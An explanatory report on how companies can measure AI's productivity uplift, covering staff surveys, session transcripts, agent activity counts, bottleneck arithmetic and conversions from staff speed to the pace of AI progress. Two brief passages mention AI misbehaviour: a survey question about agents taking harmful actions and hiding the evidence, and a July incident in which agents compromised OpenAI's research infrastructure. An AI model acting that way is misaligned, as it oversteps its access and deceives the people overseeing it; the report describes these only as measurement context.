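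The evidence that feedback helps is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on confidence and AI, cites *As confidence aligns* (2025), an experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's expressed confidence. Telling people immediately whether they were right reduced this effect but did not remove it. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, feedback meant to make people more aware of their own thinking did not significantly improve their predictions of their scores. Offering a bonus for accurate estimates did not obviously help either. Fernandes and colleagues did this in their second study, and people with AI overestimated by slightly more than in the first.

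Having people explain what they have learned may work better, at least for judging understanding. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested three ways of studying with AI on 85 participants. How well people thought they understood the material was closest to how well they actually did when they explained it to their future selves, but this was also more work.

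None of these experiments gave people feedback on their estimates of time saved. A company that already keeps timed records could test whether feedback helps by showing a random half of its staff how their past estimates compared with the measured times, then checking whether that half made better estimates the following month.

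## Asking staff without being misled

People easily misjudge how much AI helps them, but a company still has reason to ask them, because other kinds of evidence have gaps too. Trials get harder to run as AI improves. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are easy to rerun, but METR points out that they may favour tasks that take little effort to score, and that it is hard to infer the pace of research from a benchmark score. Usage records cover a huge range of real work, but only from people who chose to use AI, and only the tasks they chose to use it for.

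A survey is cheap to run inside a company, and it can include people who would refuse to give up AI for a trial. It can also cover subjects that a productivity trial would miss. For example, METR asked people what permissions they gave AI agents, how they reviewed the agents' work, and whether an AI had ever taken a harmful action and tried to hide the evidence.

### METR's four questions

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The largest group was made up of 129 academics and PhD students, followed by 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 people who had founded companies or managed staff. One question was about speed, or how long people's tasks would have taken without AI. Three were about value, which METR defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable":

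- **Months:** How many months would it have taken, without AI, to "deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month"?
- **Copies:** If the team had to replace you with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, "how many copies of you would it need to hire?"
- **Fraction:** What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

Someone who thinks AI doubles the value of their work should answer "two months", "about two copies" and "a half" to the different versions of the question. METR asked in several ways partly because people differed in which version they found most intuitive. Using each person's preferred version gave broadly similar results.

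The median was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates, and the median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

### What consistent answers can show

METR found moderate correlations between the value measures. To screen out poor-quality answers, it gave respondents points for suspicious patterns, such as claiming longer experience with AI agents than with language models in general, or listing activities that added up to at least 150% of a working week. It removed anyone with more than five points, which was only 10 of the original 359 respondents.

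This filter catches careless people better than confused ones. Suppose someone's answers to the months and fraction questions implied no change in value, but they said the team would need ten copies to replace them. They would get only four points and stay in the data. METR had some reason to be lenient, because the questions measure slightly different things. It expected the copies answers to be somewhat higher than the months answers because coordination takes effort, but did not clearly find this. It also expected the months and fraction questions to give about the same result, but they did not, so some respondents may not have thought through what their answers implied.

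A bigger problem is that all three answers depend on the same belief. Someone who wrongly thinks AI has doubled their value can answer "two months", "two copies" and "a half", and still pass every check.

METR's comparison for March 2025 has the same weakness. The survey's 1.3x for that month is close to the speedup of about 1.32x that developers in METR's first trial expected from AI at the time. The trial then measured a slowdown. The survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their 1.3x could still be right, but its match with another group's mistaken belief is little reason to trust it. They also recalled this figure a year later, when they already knew how much the tools had improved.

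METR wants to survey the same people again, which would let it compare their forecast for March 2027 with the uplift they report then.

### The highest and lowest answers

Seven respondents answered 10x or more on at least two value measures, and METR reviewed each case. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the change in value. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was mostly a gain in speed or quantity. The last two gave too little information to judge.

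Other survey designers should copy this step, but it can't show how far off the typical answer was. Seven people are 2% of the sample and barely affect a median. METR also reviewed only the highest answers, where overestimates are most likely. Reviewing a random selection from the whole range could also reveal underestimates.

METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them either more accurate or too cautious. METR also suggests explanations that don't involve misjudgement. Its staff may do different kinds of tasks, or be less able to shift their time towards work where AI adds a lot of value.

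A future survey could describe the trial to a random half of respondents before they answer, to test whether knowing about it lowers their estimates. If that half gave much lower estimates, knowledge of the trial would be a plausible reason for the low answers at METR. If both halves gave similar estimates, differences in work would become a more likely explanation. The test could not show which half's estimates were more accurate.

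### What people would pay to keep AI

METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. For someone whose income is proportional to their output, this would correspond to an uplift of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.29), or about 1.4x. An uplift of 2x would make AI worth half their income.

METR considers this weak evidence. Employers receive most of the benefit when staff produce more, so an employee might pay little to keep even a very useful tool. The answers also varied enormously, and some people would have paid more than their entire estimated wage. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed those wages from each person's employer and location.

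A better version would have real consequences. METR suggests taking away some respondents' AI for a month, with a known probability. It also suggests asking what the tools are worth to the employer, and what people would give up to keep other work tools. If they would give up nearly as much for their calendar software, the 29% would mean much less.

### Who answers

About 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. METR also recruited people through GitHub and X. It paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which may have attracted some people without strong opinions about AI. Even so, METR says its results could have significant selection bias.

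Suppose half the people on a mailing list would answer 3x and the other half 1.2x, and that 3% of the first half reply but only 1% of the second, for an overall response rate of 2%. The geometric mean of the replies is 2.4x, but it would be 1.9x if everyone replied. Sending ten times as many emails would bring in more replies but wouldn't correct the error. A company would do better to pick 60 employees at random and follow up until nearly all of them had answered than to collect 300 replies from volunteers.

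### What other surveys really asked

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported that Claude raised their productivity by 50%, compared with 20% a year earlier. About half of them responded to posts on internal Slack channels. The rest were among 207 people Anthropic contacted directly, 31% of whom replied.

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from eight answers about how Claude affected their productivity: getting less done, no significant change, or one of six bands of gains, such as "40-60% more done in the same time". The highest band was anything over 100%, and 14% of respondents chose it. The average therefore depends on what number is used for that band. Counting it as 300% instead of 100% would raise the average by 28 percentage points.

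Staff used similar bands to estimate how much of their Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened, and their answers averaged 27%. The lowest band was 0–20%, so if Anthropic used the middle of each band, the average would have been 10% even if all of the work would have happened anyway. Respondents also had to give their names, and Anthropic warns that this may have led them to exaggerate Claude's benefits.

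In November 2026, OpenAI published *Science at the Frontier*, a study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) of academics who use ChatGPT. All three researchers work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. The 251 survey participants estimated that without AI they would need 1.9 times as long to do the same amount of work at the same quality, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). They had applied for expanded access to ChatGPT and then chosen to take a survey about AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists.

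The 1.9x is an average over eight kinds of work. 许's (2026) Chinese news report on the study, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, gives almost 3x for research coding and 2x for developing ideas. If the average weights each kind of work equally, it can differ from the effect on a whole week. For example, a scientist who spends 10% of the week on coding at 3x and the rest on reading at 1.2x has a simple average of 2.1x, but the week's work would take only 1.38 times as long without AI.

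About 45% of the scientists also said they had to spend time checking or correcting the AI's answers. It is unclear whether they all allowed for that time in their estimates. The survey's most quoted result, that 98% expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, is a forecast. It came from asking how much sooner AI would bring a discovery that would otherwise take ten years, so it doesn't show that discoveries are already coming sooner.

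Another survey of scientists gave a much smaller figure. Over 600 scientists surveyed for Google reported saving nearly 7 hours a week (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). In a 40-hour week, that is an uplift of about 1.2x, whereas 1.9x would mean saving 36 hours. The two samples differ, but the wording probably matters too, because people more readily say that a task would take twice as long without AI than that AI saves them almost a full working week every week.

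The software company Atlassian also asked about hours in a survey of 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) reports that 68% of developers said they saved more than ten hours a week across all their work, not only coding. A year later, the share reporting savings of ten or more hours had fallen to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

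The fall doesn't necessarily mean AI became less helpful. In the 2026 survey, 87% of professionals still agreed AI helped them write and deliver code faster, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026). But 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-written code, which could have used up some of the savings. Developers may also have started comparing themselves with the previous year, when they already had AI. And the share of people above a fixed cutoff can change a lot even when each person's answer changes only slightly, because everyone who went from 11 hours to 9 would no longer be counted.

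Inside IT attributes the fall to greater friction in software development than before AI, and says 72% of respondents agreed. But InfoQ reports that 28% noticed clearly less friction, so the 72% could be everyone else, including people who noticed no change.

Atlassian's earlier results moved just as sharply in the other direction. The share of developers who reported saving any time rose from 38% in 2024 to 99% in 2025, according to *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*. Such large swings are hard to explain by changes in the tools alone.

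| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, speed | 349 technical workers | Time their tasks would take without AI | Median 3x |
| METR, value | The same people | Value of their work compared with having no AI | Medians from 1.4x to 2x |
| Anthropic | 132 employees | How much more they got done in the same time | Average gain of 50%, or 1.5x |
| Liao and colleagues | 251 scientists with expanded ChatGPT access | Time for equal work of equal quality without AI | Average 1.9x |
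| Codreanu and colleagues | Over 600 scientists | Hours saved per week | Nearly 7, or about 1.2x |
| Atlassian's 2026 survey, reported by InfoQ | Developers | Whether they saved ten or more hours a week | 26% did, which means at least 1.25x |

The last two multipliers assume that people worked 40 hours and would have needed the saved hours on top of that without AI.

### Writing the questions

The question should define the comparison exactly, because "without AI" could mean without any AI tools, without agents, or without the newest model. It should also specify whether only the respondent loses AI or the whole team does. It should cover a period that people can remember, such as the past month, and make clear whether it is about speed or value.

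People should be able to enter any multiplier, including one below 1 if AI makes them less productive. In early 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x. On the 2025 questionnaire, everyone reporting more than 2x would have ticked the same box. Hours saved are also a poor unit for large gains. A true speed multiplier of 3x means saving 80 hours in a 40-hour week, which few people would think to report.

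Neutral wording matters because staff can often guess which answer their employer would like. Offering six options for gains and one for losses suggests that a gain is normal. Anthropic also noted beside another question in its 2025 survey that less time spent meant "more productive". The later survey about Opus 4.6 may have pushed people the other way by mentioning capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see. METR (2026) lists this framing, the small sample and the insufficiently detailed questions among the reasons why that survey was weak evidence about risk.

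A short questionnaire could ask:

1. Think of everything you finished last month. If you alone had had no AI tools of any kind, how many months would you have needed to produce work that your team would find equally valuable?
2. How many months would it have taken you to do exactly the same tasks without AI?
3. Which of those tasks would you not have done at all without AI?
4. What is the best example of work behind your first answer, and where can a colleague see it?

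The first two answers separate value from speed, and the third helps explain the difference. The fourth makes it possible to review more than the two cases METR could inspect. A few careful questions are better than many quick ones, because METR's respondents complained of survey fatigue and METR thinks some might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer.

### Choosing whom to ask, and how often

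METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value AI helps employees produce. Managers and researchers are closer to the people who decide whether AI tools are worth the money, and METR expects their answers to be better grounded and less biased. This only works if the question is about the team. Anthropic's 2025 questionnaire asked respondents how many people they managed, but then asked only about their own productivity.

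Managers can be biased too, especially if they chose the tools. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, 60% of employees said their company treated AI use as a sign of productivity, while only 42% of leaders thought they were measuring the right things to prove AI's benefits. To get independent answers from both groups, a manager could estimate how long the team's last three projects would have taken without AI before seeing the team's estimates. If the two differ widely, those projects are worth investigating.

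Asking the same people each time makes changes easier to detect. Suppose a company surveys 100 people per round, and answers typically differ from the middle by a factor of two. With a new random sample each round, the average could appear to change by up to about 21% through chance. With the same 100 people, that falls to about 9% if each person's answers are strongly correlated between rounds (0.8). The average from a single survey of 16 people could differ from the average belief among staff by a factor of about 1.4 through chance.

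If everyone overestimates their uplift by the same factor in every survey, the trend can still be right. But people's standards can shift between surveys, as they may have done in Atlassian's. Asking people to estimate last year's uplift again, and comparing their answers with their original estimates, would reveal some of this shift.

An outside organisation can make it easier for staff to answer honestly. It can give each employee a code and follow their answers over time without the employer learning who said what. It can also publish the questions. Anthropic released its 2025 questionnaire, so anyone can see the weaknesses in it. For the Opus 4.6 survey, however, Anthropic's risk report gives only a summary of the results, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes.

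Outside access does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other AI developers. Survey questions and average answers seem less likely to reveal such information, so a company and an outside surveyor could agree, before anyone sees the results, to publish both.

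## Checking self-reports against logs and finished work

A company that surveys its staff usually has records to compare with their answers, such as transcripts of sessions with AI agents, the code people merged, the experiments they ran and the products they released. Records of individual tasks are the easiest to match to one person's answers. Finished products and new discoveries are better evidence of whether any extra speed led to results, but many things besides AI affect them.

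### Transcripts of coding sessions

METR tried to calculate uplift from 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, it divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it.

METR measured the time people spent working with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. A window counted only once, even if several agents were running. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR had one AI model shorten each transcript and another, GPT-5, judge how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed. METR told GPT-5 to give no credit for work that the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.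 Time spent on these activities still counted as time with AI, so failed attempts lowered the estimated benefit of AI.

Suppose a programmer types messages at 9:02, 9:08 and 9:41, and GPT-5 estimates that the finished work would have taken two hours by hand. The method counts two 10-minute windows and gives a speedup of 6x. That is about right if the programmer worked on something else between messages. If they spent the half hour before the last message reading the agent's code, the task took about 50 minutes and the speedup should be 2.4x.

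The results for the seven people ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 by its own staff and found that they typically differed by a factor of two to three. The correlation was high (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but a model that doubled every human estimate would have a perfect correlation. GPT-5 gave the longer time in most of the 34 cases. It tended to count a task as successful if the user quit without complaining. It also estimated the time for a generic engineer, whereas METR's staff mostly do tasks they specialise in and would have been faster.

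METR calls the result a soft upper bound on uplift because of these errors, optional tasks and hours spent away from Claude Code. Someone who gained even more from AI in other work, such as writing in a chat window, could still exceed the bound, but METR thinks this is unlikely for its own staff.

METR also asked several of the seven, at the end of a workday or the next morning, how many times faster they had done that day's Claude Code tasks than they would have without AI. Every answer was lower than the figure from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. METR's first trial might have led one to expect answers higher than the transcript figure. But GPT-5 probably overestimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI, so the low answers don't show that staff underestimated the speedup.

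The person with the largest time savings ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. METR can't tell whether running more agents caused the larger savings. If it did, trials in which people do one task at a time may understate how much time AI can save.

A self-report can be checked against transcripts only if both cover the same hours. Suppose an engineer claims to be 4x as fast overall, and the transcripts suggest a 5x speedup for five hours of an eight-hour day. If AI didn't help in the other three hours, the day's work would have taken 5 × 5 + 3 = 28 hours without AI, which is a 3.5x speedup overall. If the 5x estimate is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the overall speedup could be anywhere from 1.9x to 6.6x. The transcripts are therefore consistent with the claim of 4x, but they would be good grounds for doubting a claim of 20x.

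### Agent activity at OpenAI

Transcripts take work to interpret, and companies more often publish simple counts of activity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives several for its research organisation. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

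OpenAI updated the figures in November in a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day in October and that agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

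These figures show that researchers were doing more than trying agents out, but they don't measure how much the researchers gained. Eight hours of agent work count the same whether the agent makes no progress or finishes a project. Spending would be better evidence of value if researchers had to choose between AI and something else they wanted, but valuing their usage at list prices doesn't show that they faced that choice. Activity data are most useful for checking self-reports when usage is low, because a researcher who reports a large uplift but hardly used AI that month has probably misunderstood the question.

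Counts of code are closer to output, but METR (2026) warns that they are hard to translate into research productivity. For example, Grendel1209 (2026), in a comment on LessWrong, reads OpenAI's November charts as showing about eight times as many lines of code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising. The extra code may have done little for research, or researchers may have run larger and better experiments. They may also have lacked the computing power to run more.

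Experiments per researcher were at a record high in August. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but also with a large increase in the company's computing power. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much AI helps. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the computing power going to reinforcement learning dropped sharply.

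OpenAI observed that researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in a main internal channel, and that one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. If an agent answers a question that a colleague would have answered, the colleague saves time too, but self-reports could miss this benefit because the colleague may not think of it as help from AI.

### How often the agents succeed

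OpenAI also estimates how often agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and checks the session for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. In September, OpenAI said it had left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The Rundown AI reports that the success rate without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

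Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and this alone can change the average success rate substantially. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If researchers had delegated only these two kinds of task, and the share of checks had grown from 10% to 40%, overall success would have risen from 30% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Changes in the mix can also hide progress if people give better agents harder work.

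A success rate is also a long way from a speedup. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and that briefing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. The average time is then

0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3 hours,

which is 2.8 hours at a success rate of 23% and 2.1 hours at 46%. The researcher's speed on such tasks goes from about 1.07x to 1.4x. This is too pessimistic if a failed attempt leaves something useful or a small correction can rescue it, and corrections are common. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. It matters a great deal whether they spent one minute or one hour doing so.

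Success rates from different companies are not comparable, because the companies sort tasks differently and use different AI judges. Anthropic, which uses Claude itself as the judge, reported that Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That doesn't mean Claude was twice as good as OpenAI's agents were in October.

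A newer Anthropic measure is the share of AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its successors. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude provides some of the ratings behind this figure too.

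OpenAI also surveyed 101 of its researchers. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If that was the most they would give up, and the alternative was no AI at all, then 60 people with agents were worth 100 without. That implies a parallel labour acceleration of 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7x. This estimate is far below the eightfold rise in code, but it still relies on self-reported answers to a hypothetical question.

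The interviews may explain why researchers might value agents less than the code counts imply. Researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI sampled ideas from the work behind its GPT-6 Astra model, and researchers credited people with those ideas, but they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

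### More code, but little more software

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) follows work from code to finished software at 718 firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which helps companies track their engineering teams, and cover about 300 million events between January 2021 and March 2026. These include code changes, calendar entries and progress on tasks in the project-tracking tool Jira.

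Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI at different times. If one firm adopts agents in March and a similar one in September, the second shows roughly what would have happened to the first over the summer without agents. This works only if the two firms would otherwise have changed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long legal and security approval takes, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. If fast-growing firms tended to adopt early, the estimates would be too high.

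After firms adopted agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Older AI assistants, which mainly suggested code, had much smaller effects. But Chen and Stratton found no statistically significant increase in the number of Jira tasks or larger projects that firms completed. For agents, they rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. Because longer tasks could have hidden an increase in output, they also used machine learning to predict how long each task should take, and found no sign that tasks had become longer on average.

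Code review seems to have held firms back. After they adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied a larger gain in code and found the same problem. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases than developers who didn't use AI. Releases in popular app stores also rose, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. This suggests that counting releases can overstate the value of the extra work, though it doesn't prove that the new apps were worthless, because people don't have more time to use apps just because there are more of them.

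Both studies are hard to compare with one person's answer. Chen and Stratton's figures are averages over whole firms, including people who never used the tools, so the gains among users were probably larger. Their data end in March 2026, so they are weak evidence about the models that came out later that year. Ordinary software firms also differ from AI companies. The 12% limit therefore doesn't refute the respondents in METR's survey who thought AI had raised the value of their work by 40% or more. But it is a good reason to question a manager who sees engineers writing 30% more code and concludes that the firm must be shipping 30% more software.

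### A bottleneck calculation

A large gain in coding and a small gain in finished software can both be real. Suppose a team needs 100 hours of work for each new feature: 40 to write the code, 25 to review it, and 35 to decide what to build, test it and release it. With AI, the team writes the code five times as fast.

| | Writing code | Review | Everything else | Total hours | Features finished |
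|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 | 1x |
| Code five times as fast | 8 | 25 | 35 | 68 | 1.47x |
| Reviews also take 40% longer | 8 | 35 | 35 | 78 | 1.28x |
| Code takes no time, longer reviews | 0 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 1.43x |

An engineer on this team who says "I write code five times as fast" is right, and so is a manager who says the team finishes 28% more features. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team would finish only 43% more features.

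When AI speeds up one step and leaves the others alone, the general formula is

gain in output = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g),

where s is the share of time the step took before AI and g is how many times faster it has become. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Here s is 0.4 and g is 5, which gives the 1.47x in the second row.

The same formula applies to a computer's work. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up an important piece of code for training its Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The formula implies that this code took up only about 5% of the training time.

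The table assumes that people can move from writing code to reviewing it. If they can't, the result may be worse. Suppose a team's programmers finish 10 changes a week and separate reviewers can handle 11. AI lets the programmers finish 50 a week, but each change takes 40% longer to review. The reviewers can now handle only about 8, so the team releases about 8 changes a week instead of 10, and unreviewed code piles up.

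The formula also helps interpret Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024. If each project needed as much code as before and AI sped up only the coding, the engineers would have had to complete eight times as many projects. That would be possible only if coding had previously taken at least 87.5% of their time. More likely, AI sped up other steps too, or some of the extra code was longer than necessary or barely useful.

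Bottlenecks can also move. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it goes into the codebase, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If AI also took over most of the reviewing, the team in the table could finish many more features without its engineers writing code any faster. A company could look for its own bottleneck by recording how long changes wait at each step, before and after people get a new model.

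Some AI output is especially slow to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI revised 14 of them and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

### The pace of discovery

If AI were making researchers everywhere several times as productive, discoveries should be coming faster. In August 2026, METR looked for this speedup in public records, taking January 2026 as the date when AI's effects might start to show.

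Discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. But the count overstates the change in security risk. In cURL, a tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited also grew much more slowly than the number discovered, although exploitation can come months or years after discovery.

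METR thought mathematics had probably sped up but found the change hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July, but this count is a poor measure of their quality. In 2026, AI helped settle three problems from well-known lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, but METR considered this only weak evidence of an acceleration.

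For AI research, the most relevant records track algorithmic efficiency, or how much computing a fixed task requires. METR collected seven series on optimisation, including the time it takes to train small language and image models, the strength of a chess program on fixed hardware, and the speed of commercial software for planning and scheduling problems. None showed a clear acceleration. AI had set the latest recognised record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but people had earlier made improvements just as large.

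The chess program, Stockfish, shows what such a series can detect. Its rating has risen by about 50 points a year through better software alone. That is about 29 points over seven months, and doubling the pace would have made it 58. Testers play every version 20,000 times against the same opponent, so they would have a good chance of noticing the difference. But developers credited a language model in only one change to the program. The steady trend may mean that Stockfish's developers made little use of AI, and it is not evidence about whether AI helps developers who do use it.

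Public records can also miss progress inside AI companies, which have good reason to keep more efficient training methods secret. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Claude Fable 5 will help develop frontier models. The records have other gaps because the planning software gets a new version only once a year, and METR expects that some mistakes remain in the data because AI agents gathered it. These series are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed optimisation research in general, but we can't use them to check whether researchers at a particular AI company are right to say they work four times as fast.

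### The pace of AI capabilities

The abilities of new models are a more direct sign of how fast AI companies are progressing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test whether the pace had changed: Epoch's own index of general capability, a mathematics index, a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate.

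Any uneven series can appear to accelerate if one picks the right curve. To guard against this, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly by its errors over the next six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The exception was WeirdML, which allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but Epoch AI also had less early data for it.

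Two straight lines fitted the other three measures best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so the exact pace is uncertain. The three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models to do better. Progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

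The timing of the acceleration makes it poor evidence for uplift. Epoch AI finds that progress on its own index became 90% faster in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizon became 40% faster in October 2024. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and before then Claude wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. Coding agents can't have caused an acceleration that came before them. New training methods and more computing power are better explanations, and they could have sped up progress even if no researcher had worked any faster.

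Benchmark scores can also overstate how well models do the work that researchers give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, based on benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google found inside their own companies. The benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of that difference may come from how the companies choose and score tasks. Still, an estimate of a researcher's uplift based on a time-horizon chart could be much less accurate than the researcher's own estimate.

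A capability trend is more informative when an evaluator can also investigate its cause. In its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the speedup.

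## Converting staff speed into the pace of AI progress

If everyone at an AI company worked four times as fast, its models would not improve four times as fast. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and the chips that run these experiments don't get faster when the staff do. Some of the improvement from one model to the next comes from training with more computing power, or compute, which faster staff don't provide.

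To convert serial labour acceleration into the progress multiplier, we need to know how much the pace of research depends on staff speed, and how much of AI progress comes from research rather than larger training runs.

### Deriving the formula

Redwood Research published a simple conversion in April 2026. It starts from the assumption that if staff worked X times as fast and had X times as much compute for experiments, they would improve algorithms X times as fast. Better algorithms let a company get more capability out of the same amount of compute. One formula that fits this assumption is

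pace of algorithmic progress = s^0.55 × c^0.45,

where s is serial labour acceleration and c is the growth in compute for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both s and c doubles the pace. Doubling s alone makes it about 1.46 times as fast. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function, and Kwa's formula for code has the same form.

The essay attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If compute stays the same, c is 1 and AI speeds up only the algorithmic part:

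progress multiplier = (2/3) × s^0.55 + 1/3.

At the essay's guess of s = 1.55, algorithms improve 1.27 times as fast and the progress multiplier is about 1.2x. At s = 4, they improve 2.14 times as fast and the multiplier is about 1.75x. To double overall progress, a company would have to improve its algorithms 2.5 times as fast, because (2/3) × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That requires s = 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x.

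These constants are the judgement of one researcher, who also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with compute making up the rest. A 4x speedup of staff gives a multiplier of only about 1.3x with an exponent of 0.3, and about 2.1x with 0.7, which is more than the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. The assumption that algorithms supply two-thirds of progress matters less, since 4x would still give about 1.6x with the original exponent if they supplied only half.

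The formula also describes the pace at a single moment and ignores diminishing returns. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) includes them. It assumes that algorithms were becoming about five times as efficient per year in early 2026, and that each gain makes the next one harder. With METR's range of values, the same research effort would produce progress only 20% to 62% as fast after one fivefold gain. A company that suddenly doubles its pace reaches the harder problems sooner, so its advantage shrinks unless uplift keeps rising. A brief doubling would therefore not meet Anthropic's threshold, which the company describes roughly as two years of progress in one.

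### The dispute over doubling

Anthropic expects a much smaller effect from faster staff than Redwood does. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress this way would take uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the 4x its staff reported, or about 40x. Redwood's formula gives a progress multiplier of about 5.4x for a 40x speedup, although Redwood is less confident in the formula for speedups above 30x.

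Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but we can work out how weakly progress would have to depend on labour in the same model. If s = 40 doubles progress, then 40^a = 2.5, where a is the labour exponent. So

a = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 40 ≈ 0.25,

less than half of Redwood's 0.55. If Anthropic meant a doubling of algorithmic progress alone, the exponent would be even lower, at about 0.19.

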